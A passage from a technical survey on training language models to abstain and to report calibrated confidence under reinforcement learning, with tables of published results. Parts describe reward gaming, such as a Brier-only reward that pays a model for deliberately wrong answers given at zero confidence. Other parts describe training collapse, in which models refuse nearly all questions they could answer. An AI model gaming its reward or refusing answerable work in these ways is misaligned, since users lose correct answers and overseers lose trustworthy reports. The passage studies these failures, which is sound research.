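Its derivative with respect to p is (p − p₀)/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying by p(1 − p) cancels the denominator and leaves

p − p₀.

This pull gets stronger as abstention disappears and approaches p₀ in size. Che and colleagues state the general rule. If a regularizer's derivative with respect to a behaviour's probability grows more slowly than 1/p as p approaches zero, its pull on the log-odds vanishes. They were concerned with models that stop answering, but the formulas are the same with the roles reversed. (They call KL(reference‖policy) the "reverse" KL, whereas Li and colleagues call it the "forward" KL.)

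The table shows how strongly each regularizer pulls towards abstention when the reference model abstains 20% of the time and each regularizer has a weight of 1. It includes the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric, bounded variant of KL. The second column shows how strongly the reward pushes the other way if guesses succeed 30% of the time.

| Abstention rate | Reward's push towards answering | Entropy bonus | Usual KL | JS | Mass-covering KL |
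|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.073 | 0.021 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.0030 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.190 |
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.0069 | 0.0055 | 0.0024 | 0.199 |

At an abstention rate of 0.1%, the mass-covering penalty pulls 36 times as hard as the usual one. The JS divergence also pulls weakly when abstention is rare, although Li and colleagues group it with the mass-covering penalties.

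The reward's push also fades, by the same factor as the usual penalty's pull, so fading alone doesn't decide where the policy settles. With success probability q and a penalty of strength β, the usual penalty balances the reward at v = v₀ − q/β. For the mass-covering penalty, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective* gives the optimal probability of each response as β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With q = 0.3 and p₀ = 0.20, the two penalties lead to these abstention rates:

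| Strength β | Usual KL | Mass-covering KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.01 | about 2 in 10¹⁴ | 0.65% |
| 0.001 | effectively zero | 0.07% |

As β gets smaller, the final abstention rate falls exponentially under the usual penalty, but only roughly in proportion to β under the mass-covering penalty. At β = 0.001, the value Bottman and Oblomkov used with the usual penalty, even a mass-covering penalty would keep only one abstention in 1,500 attempts. That is enough for later training to reinforce if it rewards abstention, but too few for the model to abstain reliably when it can't answer correctly.

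A larger β would keep more abstention, but also more of the reference model's mistakes. If the reference model gets a learnable problem wrong 70% of the time, the optimal policy under a mass-covering penalty with β = 0.1 still gets it wrong about 7% of the time.

Rare correct solutions are easier to preserve, because the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions. But *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) explains that the reward increasingly dominates the gradient as the penalty's weight β shrinks, so training may lose diversity that the optimal policy would keep. At β = 0, nothing in the objective protects that diversity.

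Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that fixed penalties can fail to preserve even correct solutions. They trained Qwen and Phi models using GRPO with either the usual KL penalty or a JS penalty, and accuracy eventually dropped abruptly with both. They also grouped responses into strategies and showed that the optimal policy can put almost all its probability on the best strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. Under a binary reward, abstention has such a disadvantage whenever a guess has a reasonable chance of being correct.

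The fading of the usual KL penalty's pull also matters because spillover from answerable questions doesn't weaken just because abstention on an unanswerable one has become rare. If the unanswerable question is in the training set, the penalty's pull weakens while the spillover continues. If it isn't, as in most RLVR runs, no KL penalty acts on it directly, and the penalty can help only by limiting how much the policy changes on the training prompts.

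### Training with a mass-covering penalty

A mass-covering penalty requires responses from the reference model. Because that model is fixed, developers can sample them once, before training. Minimizing KL(reference‖policy) then amounts to supervised training on those responses. If they included abstentions, the policy would still be trained on them even after it had stopped producing them itself.

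Li and colleagues use this idea as a form of rehearsal. They first sample eight responses per problem from the starting model. If at least six are correct for a Llama model, or at least seven for a Qwen model, they normally put the problem in an anchor set, paired with a correct response from the starting model, for rehearsal during training. The remaining problems get ordinary reward training without a KL penalty.

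The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL. Bird is the benchmark closest to the training data, and Spider uses other databases. The last column averages pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird accuracy (%) | Bird pass@16 (%) | Spider pass@16 (%) | Maths pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
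| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Mass-covering KL on anchors | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS on anchors | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The usual and mass-covering penalties performed about equally well on Bird. On Spider, the usual penalty did no better than plain GRPO. In mathematics, it did worse than plain GRPO, while both anchored methods stayed close to the starting model's level. This is encouraging for abstention, because an anchor on one kind of prompt helped preserve ability on a very different kind. The harm from the usual penalty may be specific to this setting, since the penalty improved results outside mathematics in the comparison by Plyusov and colleagues.

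These methods differ in more than their choice of divergence. The anchored runs also removed from reward training the problems the model had mostly mastered, which could help by itself. With the JS penalty at a very low weight (0.01), pass@16 on Spider was 80.8%, compared with 76.7% for DAPO, which trained on all the problems. Raising the weight to 0.2 brought it to 84.1%. Removing the easy problems may therefore explain about half the improvement over DAPO. The JS penalty also worked about as well as the mass-covering KL, even though its pull weakens as a response becomes rare. That makes sense here, because the anchored responses came from problems the model usually solved, so they were unlikely to become very rare.

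Strengthening rehearsal by using every problem for both reward training and anchoring brought pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, slightly above the starting model's, but reduced accuracy to 57.4%, below plain GRPO's.

As it stands, the method would not preserve abstention, because Li and colleagues anchored only correct SQL and mathematics responses. Training on those might even strengthen a general tendency to answer. A designer could also anchor the reference model's abstentions on unanswerable questions.

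*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead approximates a mass-covering objective within each group of rollouts, because sampling from the objective's target distribution is impractical. This approximation gives no direct support to an abstention that doesn't appear in the group, whereas a stored abstention would continue to get it.

### Averaging with earlier weights

Developers can also undo part of the training afterwards by averaging the final weights with those of an earlier checkpoint:

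w = δ w_early + (1 − δ) w_late.

Dang and colleagues tested this mainly on models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which can also reduce pass@k. With δ = 1/2, the averaged Gemma-2-2B model had higher pass@1 and pass@k on school-level mathematics than the final checkpoint. GRPO also improved accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged weights than when it started from the final checkpoint.

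Zhou and Li applied the idea to their Countdown model after RLVR, blending only layers 20 to 28 of the late model with the weights from step 50. On 100 held-out problems, solution coverage rose 37%, from 0.111 to 0.152. Pass@1 rose from 0.278 to 0.305, but the difference was within the margin of error. Taking half the samples from each checkpoint instead of blending weights raised coverage to 0.211 but cut pass@1 to 0.161.

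Unlike a penalty on the training prompts, averaging weights changes the model's behaviour on every prompt, including unanswerable questions that training never used. In the earlier three-weight example, training on answerable question A reduced abstention on unanswerable question U from 60% to 39%. Averaging the initial and final weights would raise it to 49%. Abstention on A, which had fallen from 10% to 2%, would rise to 4%. Averaging reverses exactly half of the change in log-odds because the log-odds in that example are linear in the weights. The effect is less predictable in a real network, and neither Dang and colleagues nor Zhou and Li report how averaging affected abstention.

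How well a method that relies on an earlier model preserves abstention depends on how often that model abstained. Bottman and Oblomkov's model abstained on 2% of its problems before reinforcement learning, so staying close to it would preserve very little abstention. The choice of checkpoint can make a large difference. The larger Tülu 3 model abstained much more often after DPO than the base model did, so the DPO checkpoint would be the better reference during RLVR.

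## Rewards that pay for abstention or for stated confidence

Regularizers and weight averaging can at best preserve the abstention an earlier model had. A designer who wants more abstention than that has to change the reward. One option is the ternary reward, which gives credit for "I don't know" directly. Another is to make the model answer every question and state how likely its answer is to be right, so that whoever deploys it can decide which answers to withhold. Both approaches have worked in small models, but both have also failed badly.

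### Paying for "I don't know"

TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a simple example. It uses GRPO with a ternary reward and λ = 1, which sets the abstention threshold at one half, as *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that finished models largely ignore penalties stated in a prompt, and then varied the penalty λ during training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, using GRPO without division by the standard deviation. With λ = 0, about 15% of final answers were wrong and the model almost never abstained. With λ between 1 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5 to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95% of the harder ones. With λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

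They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH. The last three columns show what each model would score, per 100 problems, under different penalties for a wrong answer:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
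| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Training with λ = 1 nearly halved the errors at a cost of one point of correct answers. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 10 gave up about three correct answers for every error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if errors really are that expensive. (These figures come from the same validation problems that the researchers used to choose their checkpoints, so they may be slightly flattering.)

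The model sometimes abstains on a problem it can solve because one line of reasoning failed. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with λ = 1 got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers asked it again each time it abstained, up to 64 times, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%.

Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with a randomly chosen penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the full range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

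The right penalty depends heavily on how accurate the model already is. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining, and they varied *a*. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. They trained two models on four-option medical exam questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Before this training, and without the fifth option, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct got 46.8% right and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct got 67.5%.

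| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Granite: correct | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 78% | 56% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 41% |

Granite answered nearly every question until the required accuracy exceeded its average accuracy, and then it answered few. Qwen's average accuracy stayed above the required level throughout, and it never stopped answering altogether. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's drop was much larger than that.

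On open-ended MATH problems, the same training failed differently. Granite abstained on 0.03% of these problems before training, so only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would have contained an abstention to reinforce. After training with a = −0.25, it never abstained.

### When the penalty stops a model answering

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* offers an explanation for results like Granite's. Che and colleagues prove that a penalty for errors can drive a policy to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it would almost certainly get right, under three conditions:

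1. Answering every question would lose points on average, because the model's average accuracy is below the abstention threshold.
2. The questions share the mechanism that decides whether to answer, and that mechanism relies on a confidence signal with a limited range.
3. Abstaining is an action that the model samples during training.

In their analysis, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. For example, if each question had its own logit, the policy would end up close to Chow's rule. With a shared mechanism, the many questions on which the policy loses points make it less likely to answer any question. This spillover runs in the opposite direction from that in ordinary RLVR. Once answers are rare, the gradients from the reward and the usual KL penalty both shrink, so the policy recovers very slowly.

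Reward can rise almost to its maximum during training even if the model ends up abstaining on every question. Suppose the model has a 25% chance of answering correctly on 80% of the questions and a 95% chance on the other 20%, and the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 4.5. Answering everything earns an average of −2.36 points per question. The best policy, which answers only the easy questions, earns 0.15. Abstaining on everything earns 0, so a model that moves from answering everything to abstaining on everything gets 94% of the possible improvement in reward.

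Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions and λ = 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%. Their training mixture resembled the example. The model was right 15 to 35% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering. They averaged over groups without dividing by the standard deviation.

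On 500 held-out questions that the model could reliably answer correctly, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge even though it had almost stopped answering most of them.

A control run shows that the reward signal from the hard questions was the cause. The researchers switched off that signal but kept the KL penalty on the hard questions and the same random choices. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three paired runs. This is more direct evidence of spillover in abstention than the earlier experiments with bug reports and logic verdicts, because only the reward on other questions changed.

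A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, even though that model initially answered only 51% of the questions it knew when allowed to abstain. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to 1.0 by step 7,943. The mean probability reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions it could answer. Most of the other experiments in this section stopped well before 6,000 steps.

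### How common is the collapse?

Other groups have seen similar behaviour. In the logic puzzles, λ = 10 requires 91% accuracy and λ = 20 requires 95%, but the model trained without a penalty reached only 84%. At λ = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose sharply to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. The model never recovered at λ = 20. One possible reason for the quick recovery at λ = 10 is that the model reasoned before deciding whether to answer, so it could use more information about the particular puzzle than a forced first token can.

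In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, so attempting a task has the higher expected reward when the chance of success exceeds c. They trained a small network to navigate mazes where it could either look for the goal or walk to an easily reached safe square. With c = 0.1 it stopped using the safe square, with c = 0.2 it kept some success but soon stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 up it always went to the safe square. Training worked when c was lower than the policy's current success rate, which agrees with the first condition. Qwen3-1.7B-Base behaved similarly on mathematics, abstaining on all the training problems when c = 0.4.

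Che and colleagues give two reasons why TruthRL worked, and they apply both to TIAR, a 2026 method that adjusts the advantages of abstentions. First, both methods use a fairly mild penalty (λ = 1). Second, both may train on data for which the model's average accuracy is above one half. For instance, TruthRL's questions come with retrieved documents, which make them easier. No one has tested either explanation directly. KARL, another 2026 method, ties the reward to the limits of the model's knowledge, and its developers describe an "abstention trap" that Che and colleagues regard as the same phenomenon.

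A penalty of 1 is sometimes too harsh. Nearly all the models in the first AA-Omniscience results scored below zero at that penalty. If those models abstain whenever their confidence falls below a fixed cutoff, training with that penalty on questions like AA-Omniscience's would at first make them abstain more. This is a strong assumption, and Che and colleagues call part of this argument their least rigorous step.

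Their experiments are also limited to two Qwen2.5 models and short factual questions, and the researchers built the training mixture to meet the first condition. They didn't test refusals in free text, where a model can start to answer and then refuse. Designers who penalize errors heavily on hard questions risk causing the collapse, but its frequency in ordinary training is unknown.

### Why GRPO can ignore the size of the penalty

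When answers are rare, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, as the earlier example with seven abstentions and one answer showed. The same happens at any group size. Suppose one rollout in a group of G answers and earns R, which is either 1 or −λ, while the other G − 1 abstain and earn 0. The group mean is R/G, and the variance is

R²/G − R²/G² = R²(G − 1)/G².

The standard deviation is therefore |R|√(G − 1)/G, and the lone answer's advantage is

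(R − R/G) / (|R|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1).

The size of R cancels, so only its sign affects the advantage. If the answer is right with probability q, its average advantage is (2q − 1)√(G − 1), which is positive whenever q exceeds one half, regardless of the threshold the designer chose.

When the model answers often enough for several answers to appear in each group, the intended threshold applies again. For a question with q = 0.7 and λ = 4.5, training therefore discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. The answer rate settles at a level roughly proportional to 1/G, where G is the group size, even though the model should always abstain on this question.

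Che and colleagues tested these predictions by training only a four-parameter decision rule on signals from the language model. When answers were rare, raising λ from 1 to 4 or 9 did not change the size of the updates. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which the penalty stopped mattering by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

Subtracting the mean without dividing restores the intended threshold, but the collapse still occurred in experiments without the division. Replacing groups whose rewards are all equal, as DAPO does, doesn't help either, because the collapse then takes fewer optimizer steps but just as many rollouts.

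Rewards that adapt to the question don't avoid the cancellation either. In CalibraRL, Zhang and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the other rollouts in the group. If six rollouts answer and two abstain, each abstention gets about +0.44 when only one of the six answers is right and −0.44 when five are. The method also penalises a wrong answer more if the model gave its tokens high probabilities. It reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 31% across two models and three question-answering datasets. It discourages needless abstention while the group still contains answers to compare with. But all abstentions in a group get the same reward, so a lone answer still has an advantage of ±√(G − 1).

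### Making rare successes count for more

Arora and colleagues address the collapse by changing the objective. For each task, they maximize

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error),

where abstaining counts as "no error". The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the pull towards success doesn't fade when the model has almost stopped trying. The mass-covering KL penalty keeps its strength for a similar reason.

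The change is large when answers are rare. Suppose c = 0.4 and seven of the eight rollouts in a group abstain. With ordinary rewards and no division by the standard deviation, the lone answer gets an advantage of +0.525 if right and −0.35 if wrong, so answering gains probability when q exceeds 40%, as intended. With the new objective, leaving out a small smoothing constant, the advantages are +0.525 and −0.05, so answering gains probability when q exceeds about 9%.

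The drawback is that the objective no longer agrees with Chow's rule. If the model's success rate q is fixed and below c, the objective is highest when the model answers a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the model would answer 29% of the time, although always abstaining would give a higher reward under the original scheme. Finite groups weaken this effect on very hard problems, because a group with no correct answer does not push the model towards success.

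Arora and colleagues trained one Qwen3-4B-Base model for five levels of caution, with instructions ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME problems, the model's error rate fell from 79.1% with the least cautious instruction to 8.9% with the most cautious, while its share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 points. Mohamadi and colleagues had much less success with a single model for all penalties, but they used ordinary expected rewards and different prompts, so it isn't clear what made the difference.

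The training problems were all mathematical, but the behaviour carried over to AbstentionBench. The model's F1 score, which combines the precision of its abstentions with the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a separately trained model of similar size, scored 0.59. Rewarding a model for abstaining on problems that are too hard for it can therefore help it abstain on questions that have no answer.

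Allowing a fallback can also improve performance on the task. In Minesweeper, a fallback reward of 0.5 raised the win rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut fatal mistakes from 17% to 6%. Ordinary policy-gradient training with the same reward produced a model that neither won nor made mistakes.

### Always answer, and state a probability

The collapse can happen only if abstention is an action during training, so Che and colleagues propose removing that action. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The developer withholds answers with confidence below a chosen threshold, but only at deployment. The same trained model can then be used with any penalty for wrong answers by changing the threshold.

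The report needs a reward that favours honesty. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to assess weather forecasts, charges the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is −(Y − c)². A model that is right with probability q earns on average

−q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c²,

which is highest at c = q. A model that is right 70% of the time does best by saying 70%.

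On its own, however, this reward makes it profitable to be wrong. A model that reports its true accuracy earns −q(1 − q), which is −0.21 at 30% accuracy. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence of zero, it earns 0. Whenever accuracy is below one half, getting slightly worse raises the reward. The remedy is to add α points for a correct answer, which makes the average reward αq − q(1 − q):

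| True accuracy | Brier score alone | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 30% | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

The slope of this reward is α − 1 + 2q. When α is above 1, any improvement raises the reward. When α is exactly 1, the reward is q², which is flat at q = 0, so a model that never solves a problem gains almost nothing from its first small improvement. Che and colleagues recommend α above 1 for this reason.

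Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR; Damani and colleagues, 2025) uses α = 1. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares this reward with many others. The table below shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with four of these rewards. The first three columns cover the hardest questions in each dataset.

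| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA with sources removed | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus double-weight Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus Brier (the RLCR reward) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

The double-weight version corresponds to α = 0.5, so honest attempts lose points when accuracy is below one half. On the HotpotQA questions with sources removed, accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions but only from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy ones, which suggests that the model was giving up selectively. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The reward had in effect reintroduced abstention, with a threshold of one half, although nobody had intended that. The complete failure on DeepMath resembles the collapse under a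 ternary reward, since accuracy on that dataset was mostly below one half.

The ternary reward and the RLCR reward are closely related. Tan and colleagues show that suitable confidence rewards come from averaging ternary rewards over many thresholds. Imagine a separate quiz for each threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and let a stated confidence of c mean "enter my answer in every quiz with a threshold below c". Giving the quiz at threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) and adding up the rewards gives

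1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one.

This is exactly the RLCR reward. A ternary reward trains the model for one penalty, while RLCR trains it for all penalties at once, with most weight on the lower thresholds.

### Overconfidence after RLVR

RLVR tends to make models overconfident when it doesn't reward honest confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO. The model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it got fewer than half the problems right.

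Whether calibration also got worse depends on the measure. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For stated confidence over five mathematics benchmarks, this error fell from 0.435 to 0.372 during GRPO, partly because accuracy rose closer to the model's inflated confidence. But AUROC, here the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, fell from 0.609 to 0.532, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Withholding this model's least confident answers would therefore remove correct and wrong answers in almost the same proportions as they occur overall.

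The tendency of policy gradients to concentrate probability on one response explains overconfidence better than the objective does. Ma and colleagues attribute overconfidence to the objective, arguing that any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response, but the objective has the same value when a policy spreads its probability over many correct responses.

They also argue that when a model is overconfident, training for accuracy and training for calibration change the weights in opposite directions. Making correct responses more probable also raises average confidence, which is already too high. However, their derivation holds the accuracy target fixed, even though better accuracy would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

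DCPO, their practical proposal, rewards the two parts of a response separately. The advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens depends only on correctness, and the advantage for the tokens that state the confidence depends only on calibration. This keeps the calibration reward from encouraging deliberately bad answers. The confidence target combines the correctness of each answer with the average accuracy of its group, which is a steadier signal.

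| Qwen3-8B, average of five benchmarks | Accuracy | Calibration error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues say that RLCR improves calibration but lowers accuracy. Its average accuracy is less than one point below GRPO's when both models have to state a confidence, and about four points below GRPO's 60.4% when neither has to. The gap is larger on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with GRPO, and on a recent set of coding problems it was 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% with GRPO. With α = 1, the reward for improving is weakest where accuracy is low, which could contribute to the larger gap on hard problems.

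Separating the two rewards seems to matter. Combining them while keeping the other parts of DCPO lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and doubled calibration error to 0.258.

### Does stated confidence track correctness?

All of this assumes that a model can learn to report its chance of being right. Che and colleagues cite a serious objection from Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that reported confidence tracks a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. A model whose reasoning has committed it to a wrong answer would then report high confidence, and a confidence threshold at deployment would not filter the answer out.

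The AUROC of 0.532 after plain GRPO fits the objection. Training on the confidence itself raises the AUROC considerably, to an average of 0.753 with RLCR and to 0.951 on the 2025 AIME with DCPO. After suitable training, stated confidence can therefore be very informative about correctness, at least on mathematics problems like those in the training set. These figures don't rule out a role for commitment, since a model may well commit more firmly to correct answers. A better test would be to have the model argue for a wrong answer that someone else supplied and check whether its confidence rises.

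Che and colleagues avoided the issue in their experiments by reading confidence from the model's internal state with a linear classifier, which they trained alongside the model with α = 2. They used the same questions on which the ternary reward had caused the collapse. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that would pass the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy also rose. In the single 7-billion-parameter run, the share reached 98%. They didn't test confidence stated in words.

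When training on abstention works, it may beat a threshold on stated confidence. Arora and colleagues found that their method gave more correct answers than RLCR at the same error rate, on mathematics at two model sizes. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained with their ternary reward did as well as an RLCR-style model when errors carried no penalty, and better when they did. The results agree, although both groups were testing their own methods against someone else's. A carefully chosen ternary reward may be the better choice for a designer who knows in advance how serious an error is, while stated confidence is more useful when that varies between users.

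Rewarding stated confidence also lets a model learn from questions that have no answer, which a binary reward does not. Under the RLCR reward, a made-up answer earns −0.81 with a confidence of 0.9 and −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1, so training can lower the model's confidence on these questions even if it never abstains. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the model should instead learn to say "not enough information" with full confidence, which would require a checker that accepts that answer as correct.

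## Data mixtures and the order of training

Developers can add unanswerable questions to the training set and give "I don't know" the full reward on them. Abstention is then usually the only correct answer, so it no longer competes with a more common correct solution to the same prompt. Training on any group of sampled responses that contains both an abstention and an attempted answer makes abstention more probable on that prompt. However, the policy may abstain too rarely to produce such groups.

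### Rewarded but rarely sampled

The chance that a group contains at least one abstention depends on how often the model abstains to begin with:

| Abstention rate on the prompt | Group of 8 | Group of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

When one rollout in a group of eight abstains on an unanswerable question, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so a single abstention has a large effect. But if the model abstains in 0.1% of rollouts, only about one group in 125 contains an abstention.

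Meanwhile, the answerable questions in the training set push abstention down. The earlier formula for spillover gives a rough condition for the unanswerable ones to win. Let s be their share of the training set, a the model's accuracy on the answerable questions, and c the coupling between the two kinds of question (1 if an update on either kind moves both equally). If the model abstains equally often on both kinds, the average update raises abstention on unanswerable questions only when

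s > (1 − s) × a × c.

If accuracy is 50%, the share of unanswerable questions must exceed 33% when the coupling is 1, 20% when it is 0.5, and about 5% when it is 0.1. A smaller share is enough if the model already abstains more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. More rollouts per prompt would help with a shortage of samples but wouldn't change the required share.

### How large a share is enough?

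In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao used OpenAI's o3-mini to make ordinary problems unanswerable. It could delete a necessary condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. For example, three children share 600 marbles, and the altered problem asks how many a fourth child has. Two of the researchers checked a random sample and judged 87% of the alterations correct. That figure is uncertain because the two agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If an altered problem still has an answer, the reward trains the model to abstain on a problem it could solve.

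They replaced 0, 1, 10, 30 or 50% of the 40,000 training problems with altered ones. These are the abstention rates with a 10% share, and the changes in accuracy compared with ordinary RLVR:

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM | Accuracy, average of five maths tests | Accuracy, AMC 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 94% | 73% | −2.8 points | −8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85% | 99% | 90% | −3.6 points | −7 points |
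| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 4% | 35% | 1% | −2.2 points | −10 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79% | 70% | 75% | −2.0 points | −3 points |

(The accuracy changes are recalculated from the published accuracies, because some of the printed differences are wrong. The paper gives Llama's fall from 83% to 79% on GSM8K as one point, for example.)

For three of the four models, abstention on UMWP rose from at most 8% to about 80% or more, while average accuracy fell by two to four points. Accuracy fell further on AMC 23, but that set has only 40 competition problems. The largest drop was in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had hardly learned to abstain on mathematics, so needless abstention probably doesn't explain it.

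Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable had little effect on any model. Raising the share from 10% to 30% increased Qwen2.5-7B's average abstention on the three unanswerable sets from about 80% to 95%, and raising it to 50% brought no further increase. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems to 45% with a 50% share, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model abstained about 15% of the time at a 10% share and 90% at a 30% share, and it lost little accuracy until the share reached 50%.

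That model may have needed a larger share because it almost never sampled an abstention. The calculation for groups of eight is only an illustration here, because Song and colleagues used PPO with one rollout per problem. PPO's baseline comes from a second network, so it can reinforce an abstention without comparing it with other rollouts, and the relevant count is the total number of abstentions in the run. Each run produced about 205,000 rollouts. With a 10% share, about 20,500 were on unanswerable problems, which would include only about 20 abstentions at a rate of 0.1%. Abstention also rose steeply in this model once it began to rise, as one would expect if reinforcing a few lucky samples made further abstentions more likely.

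However, pressure from the other 99% of the problems is a better explanation for the results with a 1% share than a lack of sampled abstentions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before training. Even if it abstained on only 5% of the altered problems, about 100 of its 2,000 rollouts on them would have earned the reward, yet training had little effect. The same pressure could explain the smaller model's results. By the rough condition above, a 10% share fails and a 30% share succeeds whenever a × c is between 0.11 and 0.43, which covers most couplings at an accuracy of 50%. The smaller model also had a limit of 3,000 tokens per response instead of 8,000, which may have cut off some reasoning before it reached "I don't know".

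An inexpensive experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by keeping the share at 10% but first fine-tuning the model on a few examples of abstention. Abstention should then keep growing during reinforcement learning if sampling was the obstacle, and fall again if the answerable problems were pushing it down.

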